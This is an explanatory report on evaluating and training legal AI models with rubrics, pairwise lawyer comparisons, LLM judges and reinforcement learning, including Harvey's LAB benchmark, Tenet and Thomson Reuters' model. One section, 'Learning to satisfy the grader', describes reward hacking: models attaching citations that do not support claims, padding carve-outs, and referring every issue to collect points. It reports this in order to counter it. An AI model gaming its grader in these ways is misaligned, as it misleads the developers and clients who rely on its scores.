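A rubric written for a specific case can help a judge catch omissions in an answer. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a couple divorced on paper, continued to live together, and later disputed who owned some lottery winnings. One model's answer got 76.5 points out of 80 from a judge without a rubric for the case, but only 49 from a judge that had one. The answer reached the right conclusion but left out a step in the reasoning and a relevant article of the Civil Code. Shi and colleagues chose this example to make their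 point, so the usual difference may be smaller.

Their rubrics for legal consultations are the most relevant to missing deal context. The client's story omits important facts, and the model earns points for asking about them. A rubric for the payroll contract could also give points for asking about the deal. Comparing two finished clauses would give no credit for those questions.

Shi and colleagues also included 40 tasks on drafting court documents, and scored documents for plaintiffs and defendants separately. Of the 24 models they tested, 23 did worse for plaintiffs, which an average over both sides would have hidden. The models tended to follow instructions too readily, for instance by preparing a lawsuit for a client who had no right to sue.

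### Pass-or-fail review

The simplest rubric has only a few criteria and no points. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project led by the lawyer Anna Guo, used one in a study of contract drafting published in September 2025. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that the study compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. A draft counted as reliable if it followed the instructions, was factually accurate and was legally adequate.

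The lawyers' drafts passed 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools' drafts averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 73.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the best lawyer. If that lawyer completed all 30 tasks, the tool passed one more task than the lawyer, 22 to 21. The tools tested are now more than a year old.

Label Studio, whose software the project used, describes the review process in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*. Two LLM judges assessed each draft, and lawyers decided the cases in which the judges disagreed. Lawyers also made spot checks, and the project added context for individual tasks where the general criteria weren't enough. This saves a lot of expert time. But if neither judge has a relevant fact about the deal, they may agree on the wrong answer, and a lawyer would see the draft only if it was picked for a spot check.

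Pass-or-fail labels work well for plain mistakes, such as when a lawyer wrote a 9% penalty for a task that required 10%. They work less well when the size of the mistake matters. If the client needs a cap of at least $2 million, $1.9 million and $120,000 both fail, although the first might be an acceptable compromise. If the instructions don't mention an amount, both might pass.

The choice of criteria can also determine whether the lawyers or the tools look better. In tasks with high legal risks, specialized legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of drafts and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none. A criterion that rewarded warnings would favor the tools, even though a lawyer might normally raise the problem in a call or an email. According to LawNext, the lawyers were better at understanding what the client wanted and avoiding unnecessary concessions. A draft that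 conceded too much could still be consistent with the instructions, factually accurate and legally adequate.

### How well language models match lawyers

Few developers can afford to have lawyers judge every draft, so it matters whether a model can apply either method instead of a lawyer. In JudgmentBench, comparisons also worked better than rubrics for all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges. The table shows how often lawyers and four of the models matched the intended order.

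| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The better output was nearly always longer, so a judge that simply picked the longer one would score close to 100%. A high score here therefore doesn't mean that a model judges as lawyers do.

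Yang and colleagues directly compared the two GPT models' orderings of the three levels with the lawyers' ordering. With comparisons, the correlation averaged 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for GPT-5.4-mini. With rubrics, it was only 0.200 and 0.242. The smaller model may match the lawyers better partly because its choices and theirs are related to presentation in similar ways. Features such as length, headings and lists predicted its choices fairly well, the lawyers' choices somewhat less well, and GPT-5.4's choices only slightly better than chance.

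Penalties explain much of GPT-5.4's trouble with rubrics. On average, it gave excellent outputs 10.3 points and deducted 3.0, leaving 7.3. It gave intermediate outputs 9.4 points and deducted 1.9, leaving 7.5. A longer answer gives a grader more to fault. Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 scored excellent work above intermediate work rose from 37% to 83%. Similarly, a model that loses points for every ambiguous carve-out in a contract may learn to omit carve-outs.

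Model judges seem to match experts much better in the Chinese benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had three experts score six models' answers to 50 questions. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, and put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, whose scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.86 for consultations, 0.81 for case analysis and 0.72 for drafting. The drafting figure may rest on very few tasks, since the check used only a sample of the 40 drafting tasks.

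These judges had an easier task than those in JudgmentBench. The six models in LexRubric's check had overall scores ranging from 56% to 75%, whereas a single model wrote all of JudgmentBench's outputs. Mistakes on individual criteria also tend to cancel out over 50 questions. Such mistakes matter more when a developer uses the score of a single draft as a reward. With 79% agreement, the judge would differ from an expert on about four of a typical draft's 19 criteria, which might include the size of the cap.

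### Adding a reason to a comparison

Rubrics preserve deal context better than comparisons do, because their authors have to put it into words. If the developer loses the deal brief, a model can still learn something about the client from the criterion "at least $2 million for leaked data", which it couldn't do from the label "B". But a comparison lets the lawyer consider something nobody listed in advance, such as draft A's five-day deadline. A developer could get both benefits by having lawyers compare drafts using a deal brief and record the reason for each choice.

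Huang and colleagues combined the two methods in the opposite order for LegalRewardBench. Annotators wrote rubrics from reference answers, and a program or a model scored the candidate answers. The researchers then formed pairs in which the higher-scoring answer led by at least 10%, and people checked each pair against the rubric. The resulting preferences are consistent and easy to audit, but they depend on what the rubric's author foresaw. Draft A would enter the dataset as the better clause, and someone checking it against the rubric would probably approve that label.

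If the lawyer compares the drafts first, the record for the payroll contract might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deal brief | The client is the payroll customer. A leak could cost $4 million. The supplier's insurance pays up to $2 million. |
| Choice | Draft B |
| Deciding reason | Draft A's five-day deadline would defeat most claims. |
| What would reverse the choice | A deadline that starts when the customer discovers the leak |

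The deciding reason can become a new criterion, such as "the deadline for claims cannot pass before the customer knows about the leak", which an LLM judge could apply to other drafts for the same client. A developer can use the last entry to change draft A so that the preference should reverse, and so get a second useful pair from the same work.

That second pair also tests whether the stated reason was the real one. People can choose a draft because it is longer or looks more polished, then find a legal reason afterwards. The developer could correct the deadline in draft A and show both drafts to another lawyer with the same brief. If that lawyer chooses A for its higher limit, the deadline probably decided the first comparison. If the lawyer still chooses B, something else may have mattered more, or the two lawyers may have different priorities. The developer should also randomize which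 draft is longer. Lawyers should be able to answer "it depends" and name the missing fact, which JudgmentBench didn't allow.

Several lawyers should compare at least some of the same pairs. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) assumes that experts may reasonably disagree about which legal work is better. It uses comparisons from multiple attorneys, and one proposed use is to rank models separately for each attorney. These rankings would be more informative if the attorneys also recorded their reasons. If two attorneys favor different models, their reasons might show that one cares most about high limits and the other about short clauses, and a client could decide which it wants.

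At $550 an hour, JudgmentBench's median comparison would cost about $18 and its median rubric score about $43. If writing the reason for the choice and the fact that would reverse it took another minute and a half, the comparison would cost about $31. The lawyer would also need time to read the brief, but one reading could cover several pairs from the same deal.

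## Training on whole client matters

In 2026, legal AI developers began to train models on finished pieces of client work, which lawyers call matters. They give the model a short instruction from a partner (a senior lawyer at a firm) and a folder of documents about one client's deal. The model works through the folder with search and editing tools, and a judge scores the result against criteria written for that deal alone. For the payroll customer, the folder might hold the supplier's draft contract, its insurance certificate, an email about the January deadline and forty unimportant documents. The model gets no deal brief, so it has to work out the deal context from the files.

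### Harvey's benchmark of client matters

The main public example is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. The instructions average fifty words. The team started from real matters, split them into the jobs a partner would delegate, and used software to generate large numbers of documents and scenarios.

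One task concerns change-of-control provisions, which give a company's contract partners rights, such as a right to terminate, if the company changes owners. A buyer plans to acquire the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The task folder contains eight important contracts, plus documents that may or may not be relevant, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The model has to find the provisions, assess the risk each one poses to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

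The rubric has 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's designers planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on matters such as the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. To meet one criterion, the memo must report that a license from a company called Pinnacle would stop being exclusive after the sale. Under others, it must state the total financial exposure, give a single timetable for consents and waivers, and reconcile the contracts' differing definitions of a change of control.

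A lawyer who saw only the Pinnacle clause might rate it as good drafting. But how much it could hurt the buyer depends on the deal, specifically on how much of Crestview's value comes from the exclusive license.

LAB counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues reason that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the two missing risks could change the price or surface after the sale. Developers also report the share of criteria met, which is much higher than the share of tasks passed.

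LAB: Contracts, the 500-task extension for in-house lawyers, is closer to clause drafting. Its folders can include a playbook, emails, internal memos and earlier versions of the contract. In an example from Grupen and colleagues, the other side has returned a services agreement after several rounds and now wants larger credits for downtime, a right to terminate after a single bad month, a data-breach indemnity above the general cap, a 50% fee for early termination, and Delaware law. The emails record what each side has already conceded.

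The correct response differs by clause. The model should accept the general indemnity cap, on which the parties have converged, and keep negotiating the credits, which are within its authority. It should reject the one-month termination right and refer the choice of law to a human. It then produces the next redline and an internal list of open issues.

A criterion can reward a model for referring an offer like the hospital's five-year term to the client, which fixes a weakness of labels that record only compliance with a playbook. LAB: Contracts also has criteria for edits that the model should not make. But the instruction specifies what kind of step comes next. Grupen and colleagues want future tasks to cover a wider range of bargaining power and to make the model decide whether to negotiate, escalate or walk away.

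### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey built Tenet by training Kimi K3 on about 1,750 matters with the same structure as LAB's. It used synthetic, public and expert-written data, but no customer data. The data company Mercor helped Harvey build the expert datasets and correct the synthetic ones.

The model makes eight separate attempts at each matter. In each one it searches the folder, reads documents, drafts, and saves its finished files, which can take more than a thousand steps. An LLM judge, Kimi 2.6, then checks the files against the matter's rubric, which has 50 criteria on average. The reward has three parts:

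reward = w₁ × share of criteria met + w₂ × share of legal issues solved + w₃ × (1 if the work meets every criterion, otherwise 0)

Harvey describes the second part as a count of issues solved and does not give the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each part is a share, as written here, and that the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attempt at the Crestview memo meets 52 of the 57 criteria and fully solves seven of the nine issues. Its reward is 0.6 × 52/57 + 0.3 × 7/9 + 0, or about 0.78. If the five unmet criteria had all belonged to one issue, the model would have solved eight issues and earned about 0.81.

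With these weights, the last missing criterion adds far more to the score than the others. A memo that meets 56 criteria and solves eight issues scores 0.856, and a perfect memo scores 1, so the last criterion adds 0.144. A criterion that neither completes an issue nor perfects the memo adds only 0.011. This weighting encourages the model to finish work that is nearly right.

The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other seven at the same matter:

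advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the group averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attempt that earned 0.78 has an advantage of +1.6, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt. In a group that averages 0.85 with the same standard deviation, the same memo would have an advantage of −1.4, and training would discourage it. Each update uses eight matters, or 64 attempts. When the attempts in a group are nearly tied, the judge scores them again, because small scoring errors could otherwise decide which ones training favors. Harvey also slightly favors shorter work within each group, a sensible precaution because length strongly influenced the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

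Comparing attempts with one another can't correct a mistake they all make. If all eight drafts of the payroll contract propose a cap of $120,000, they all fail the criterion that requires $2 million. All eight rewards drop by the same amount, so the advantages don't change and the model learns nothing about the cap. Training can favor the correct cap only if at least one attempt includes it. A lawyer could teach it directly by writing out the correct clause.

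### A large gain on legal files and a small one on contracts

Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey on the training, gives these results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks fully passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB: Contracts, tasks fully passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| RedlineBench, overall score | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |

The LAB result is a substantial improvement, and the running cost rose only from $5.62 to $5.92 per task. The cost per fully passed task, which is the running cost divided by the pass rate, fell from about $52 to $30. A law firm would save less than this, because a lawyer still has to read all the work to find the fifth of tasks that are complete.

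The improvement on contracts could easily be luck. The test has 50 tasks, so two percentage points is one task. The scores are consistent with 14 and 17 passes over three runs, but Harvey does not say how many runs it made. Tenet's 11.3% was the best score Harvey reported for any model, and it still means Tenet failed about eight contract tasks in nine.

RedlineBench is better evidence that the training helped with contracts, because Tenet was not trained on that test. Tenet gained 15.2 points on APEX Agents, Mercor's test of longer professional tasks, but Harvey ran it with Harvey's own software tools. Kimi K3 scores 67.5% with the same tools, so training accounts for only about 6.5 of those points, similar to the 6.2-point gain on RedlineBench.

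None of this shows that Tenet is better than the newest general models. Harvey did the scoring itself, in a slightly modified setup, so Tenet's 19.7% isn't directly comparable with the scores Vals AI reports for other models.

The method has worked best on tasks that mostly require finding things. In due diligence, lawyers check a company's documents for problems before a client buys it. Harvey used reinforcement learning to train a different model for this task, and the share of criteria the model met rose from 29.9% to 63.0% on 50 sets of documents not used in training. With the company Engram, Harvey also trained a small model to search a simulated law firm's past matters for precedents. The share of criteria met rose by more than 15%, and completed searches used 58% less text. A precedent is safer to copy when the lawyer can also see the matter it came from. The hospital's lawyer could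 have seen at once that the cap of one year's fees came from a purchase of scheduling software.

### Why few tasks pass completely

Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes a separate run that trained GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on LAB tasks and tested it on 180 others with about 10,000 criteria. After training, the model met 91.3% of the criteria, up from 85.3%, and fully passed 12.6% of the tasks, up from 5.9%.

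Both models passed whole tasks far more often than they would have if they met each criterion independently. A task in this test has about 55 criteria. If the trained model had an independent 91.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about 0.7% of the time (0.913⁵⁵). Its actual rate was about nineteen times as high. For the untrained model, the same calculation gives 0.02%, while the actual rate was 5.9%.

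Some tasks have many failures and others have none. This may be partly because rubrics vary in length, and a task with ten criteria is much easier to pass than one with a hundred. A single mistake can also cause many failures, because each criterion applies to a particular file and a model that doesn't produce that file fails every criterion for it. In one task, a memo on the proposed purchase of a company called Prism, the untrained model wasted much of its effort on faulty attempts to produce the document and discussed the wrong acquisition. It met 6.1% of the criteria. After training, it met 80.3%.

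Applied Compute attributed much of the improvement to three changes in the model's behavior. The model learned to always produce its files, which turned 185 criteria from fail to pass. It became more exact, for instance by no longer rounding 1.9 to 2 mid-calculation, which turned another 243. It also invented fewer facts, which turned 70. These changes total 498 criteria, compared with a net improvement of about 600, although some criteria presumably went from pass to fail.

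Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports the largest gains where document use, factual grounding and complete files mattered most. Those skills matter to the payroll customer because a drafter that overlooks the insurance certificate could arrive at a $2 million cap only by luck. But any lawyer would object to a missing file or an invented fact, whichever side the client was on, so the results give much less evidence about whether the model got better at choosing terms for a particular client.

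### Consistent graders and correct graders

Applied Compute also tested the graders. It had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score work from 50 tasks with over 2,500 criteria in total, and the two models agreed on more than 95% of the criteria. It treated the answers they agreed on as correct and checked cheaper models against them. GPT-5 Mini matched over 97% of these answers, so Applied Compute used it as the grader. This reduced the cost of grading to between a fortieth and a hundredth of the original amount, depending on how many criteria the model checked at once.

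No lawyer took part in that comparison. Two models can agree because the work clearly meets the criterion, or because they misread a clause in the same way. For example, both might pass a draft for including a carve-out for leaked data and overlook the schedule that cancels it. Leaving out the criteria on which the two models disagreed probably removed many of the hardest ones, so the 97% applies mainly to the easier criteria.

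Small grading errors matter a great deal when a task has to pass every criterion. If a judge marks 3% of criteria wrongly at random, a flawless memo with 55 criteria would get a perfect score only 19% of the time (0.97⁵⁵). Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but some good work must still miss the bonus for a perfect score.

Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, the technical report on Thomson Reuters' own language model, separate two properties that a grader needs. One is calibration, meaning that its scores rise and fall with quality as experts judge it. The other is reliability, meaning that the differences between its scores for different answers are larger than its own random variation. They measure reliability by having the judge score the same answers repeatedly:

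signal-to-noise ratio = √(V / J − 1)

V is the variance of the scores across different answers to one request, each scored once. J is the variance of the scores when the judge scores the same answer repeatedly. Suppose the scores for eight drafts of a liability cap have a variance of 0.04, and repeated scores for one draft have a variance of 0.01. The ratio is √3, or about 1.7. If the repeated scores also had a variance of 0.04, the ratio would be zero and the model would be training on noise.

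The ratio test is an easy way to reject an inconsistent judge, but it can't show that a consistent judge is right. A judge that always gave the longest draft the highest score would do very well on it. Chen and colleagues therefore use the ratio only for initial screening, and rely on experts' rubrics and comparisons to establish that a reward measures the right thing.

### How Thomson Reuters scored drafting

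Thomson Reuters trained Thomson from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The company used more expert input than a typical LLM-graded project, but scored drafting more generally than Harvey did. Legal experts wrote requests like those they would give an AI tool at work. They kept to their own fields and to requests for which they had a clear idea of the right answer, and were told not to use language models to write them. Experts also refined the scoring criteria.

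Thomson's drafting requests all share one rubric, whereas LAB has a new one for every matter. An LLM judge scores each draft from 1 to 7 on whether it follows the request, has a complete structure, is sound in substance and authority, and uses precise language. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A response that isn't the requested type of document gets zero.

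A single bad score lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of (7 × 7 × 7 × 1)^(1/4), or about 4.3. The geometric mean is a compromise between the ordinary average, which can hide a serious fault, and Narayanan and Singh's rule, which uses only the worst score.

The judge scores whether a clause suits the client under "client-objective alignment", which is in a separate rubric for transactional work and not among the four drafting criteria. That rubric also covers awareness of the market and of the jurisdiction, and the judge scores each of the three only where it applies. If a user asks Thomson for "a liability cap for a payroll contract" without naming a side, the supplier's cap of twelve months' fees could earn top marks for drafting. If the request names the customer and the $4 million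 risk, the judge still has to decide what limit the customer needs, because the rubric has no figure for this deal.

During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the reward for drafting rose early and then fell partway back. The reward for transactional work rose and levelled off, while the reward for general legal reasoning kept rising. Chen and colleagues don't establish why. The model may have had little left to gain on such broad criteria, or training on other tasks may have pulled it in a different direction.

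Like Tenet, Thomson improved more on LAB than on contract tests. Its LAB score, which appears to be the share of criteria met, rose from 70.6% for the original Qwen model to 85.7%, while its average on six tests of contract understanding rose only from 68.4% to 71.0%. In blind comparisons, legal experts preferred its answers to those of five OpenAI and Anthropic systems 54% to 64% of the time. But Thomson had access to licensed legal databases, while the other systems had access to the web, so these comparisons are between whole products rather than training methods.

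Chen and colleagues also found a way to get legal training data without new expert labels. A model reads a passage by a legal expert and writes a question that the passage answers. Several models then answer the question without seeing the passage, and a judge that can see the passage picks the better and worse answers. This suits questions of law because the passage serves as an answer key. A signed contract wouldn't work as well because it shows only what the hospital accepted, not what its lawyer should have asked for.

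According to Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson*, the Thomson model's first commercial use will be answering customers' questions about up to 10,000 documents at a time, not drafting. Each answer will be traceable to its source, so a lawyer can check it by opening the document.

### Points for facts, points for judgment

Different graders should apply a good rubric item in the same way, which encourages rubric writers to ask about facts. For Thomson's research tasks, each item had to be clear enough that a professional in the same field could score it without experience of the particular topic. Chen and colleagues rejected "Does the response describe the difference between expert determinations and arbitration?" and replaced it with a question about one specific difference. The new question is easier to score consistently, but an answer that explains a different and more important distinction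 would get no credit.

For the payroll contract, an author might write these two criteria:

- The draft comments mention that the supplier's insurance pays up to $2 million.
- The proposed cap is one that the supplier could accept and the customer could live with.

The first criterion is easy to grade, and a model can meet it by copying a sentence from the insurance certificate. The second describes the work the client is paying for, but graders would disagree about whether a draft meets it. An author who wants agreement would probably replace it with "The proposed cap is at least $2 million." That version is still useful because it records an expert's judgment for this deal, but the model learns the answer without learning when a different figure would be better.

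Applied Compute found that its best graders gave the same mark at least 98.9% of the time when they rescored a criterion, and took this as a sign that few criteria were ambiguous. It may equally mean that few of the criteria require much judgment.

The closed folder also makes the work easier than legal practice, because the designers include the relevant facts and a model that reads everything will find what it needs. The payroll customer's real file might not mention the supplier's insurance, and a good lawyer would ask about it. Chen and colleagues tested a related skill with legal questions that lacked an essential fact, such as the jurisdiction or which party the client was. Thomson scored 57.9%, up from 52.7% for the original Qwen model, and the four large proprietary models in the same table scored between 51.0% and 57.0%. Training can improve this skill, but a model trained on complete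 folders may have had little practice at noticing that a document is missing.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

Any model that trains against a rubric for long enough will find the easiest ways to score points. Applied Compute warns that a capable model will exploit any loophole in the criteria or the software around them, so the company put a lot of effort into its graders before training.

In Thomson's training, for example, one reward depended on whether the sources in an answer supported its claims. In the smaller version of the model, claims with no citation fell from 13% of the total to about 1%, mostly in the first half of the run, because attaching a citation is easy. Claims with an irrelevant citation fell only from 19% to 14%. The share of claims fully supported by their cited sources rose from 47% to 65%, so the model also learned to cite sources that support its claims, but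 it learned to attach citations faster and more completely.

When developers know that a reward rule would be easy to exploit, they can add another rule to prevent it. For this reason, Thomson's reward penalizes an answer for repeatedly citing the same source, and other rewards penalize irrelevant claims and sentences that don't affect the advice.

A model drafting contracts would have its own shortcuts. If the rubric gives a point for every suitable carve-out, the model can include every carve-out it has learned. If some tasks reward referring a difficult issue to the client, it can refer every issue, including those the lawyer should resolve. It could also add the $2 million limit that the rubric requires, but with a five-day deadline for claims, which the rubric doesn't mention. Criteria for unnecessary edits, like those in LAB: Contracts, deal with the first two problems. The third is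 harder to prevent because someone has to anticipate the deadline before it appears in a draft. As a practical safeguard, lawyers can read a sample of the highest-scoring drafts throughout training, compare them in pairs, and add a criterion whenever a draft scored well for a bad reason.

### Which clause earned the reward?

One score for a whole contract doesn't identify which clauses were good, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. The algorithm that Harvey and Thomson Reuters used applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an attempt, so training reinforces a bad clause in an above-average draft along with the good ones.

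Suppose a rubric for the payroll contract has three criteria about the liability cap and one about termination, and each clause in a draft is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The values in the last column are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Cap | Termination clause | Criteria met | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Bad | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | Bad | Good | 1 | −1 |
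| 3 | Good | Good | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | Bad | Bad | 0 | −2 |

If the model makes all four attempts, both termination clauses get the right credit. The good clause appears in attempts 2 and 3, for a total of +1, and the bad one in attempts 1 and 4, for a total of −1. If the model makes only attempts 1 and 2, the average is still two criteria, but the bad clause gets +1 and the good one −1. Training would then teach the model to write the bad clause, because it happened to appear alongside a good cap.

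Such accidental pairings cancel out over more attempts and more matters, but with eight attempts and perhaps thirty clauses in a contract, each group will contain many of them. Other pairings are systematic. A model that drafts aggressively for the customer may tend to write both a high cap and an unreasonable termination right, and training would then reward or penalize the two clauses together however many attempts the model makes.

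Chen and colleagues face the same problem in legal research, where one final report depends on many searches and decisions. They train some steps separately, such as planning the research and writing the report, each with its own reward. They then train the model on whole research tasks, but acknowledge that this stage doesn't resolve how to divide credit among individual actions.

In contract work, the rubric already contains some information about which clauses are at fault. The judge records a pass or fail for every criterion, and Grupen and colleagues suggest using these results in training. A developer could match each criterion to the clause it concerns and apply the reward only to that text. This would work for a wrong clause number, but it could penalize the wrong clause when clauses interact. For example, if a data schedule cancels an exception in the indemnity, the failed criterion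 concerns the indemnity but the fault lies in the schedule.

Lawyers' labels for individual clauses would be useful here if the lawyer had read the matter. A score for a whole matter takes the deal into account but doesn't show which clauses raised or lowered it, and a lawyer who rates a clause in isolation can't tell whether it suits the deal. A lawyer who has spent an hour on the payroll folder could mark each clause of a draft as right or wrong for that customer in a few more minutes, giving the developer about thirty labels from one reading of the file.

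### The missing comparison

These training runs show that developers can improve legal models without collecting isolated ratings. Whether isolated ratings would have worked worse is unknown, because none of the runs compared training on isolated clause labels with training on the same labels plus the deal. The runs introduced instructions, documents, tools and criteria together, so the gains could come from any of them. Applied Compute's analysis suggests that a good part came from reliable file handling and exact figures.

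A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Lawyers would label clauses after reading a brief for each deal. A developer would then train three copies of one model on identical clauses and labels, the first with no brief, the second with the correct brief, and the third with a brief from another deal. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether any benefit comes from the facts of the deal rather than from the extra text.

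The test should use pairs of new matters, like the pairs Pitis and colleagues built, in which changing one fact reverses the lawyers' choice. A model that ignores the deal would then score 50%. The test should also include plain drafting faults, such as an undefined term, which all three copies should handle about equally well. If the correct brief also improved results on these faults, the briefs would be doing something other than supplying deal context.

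Such a test needs fewer matters than a benchmark that requires perfect work. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases per model is 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the average success rate and d is the difference to detect. Confirming Tenet's rise from 9.3% to 11.3% on contracts would take about 3,700 tasks. If the correct brief raised the share of right choices from 50% to 70%, about 100 matters would be enough to detect the increase.
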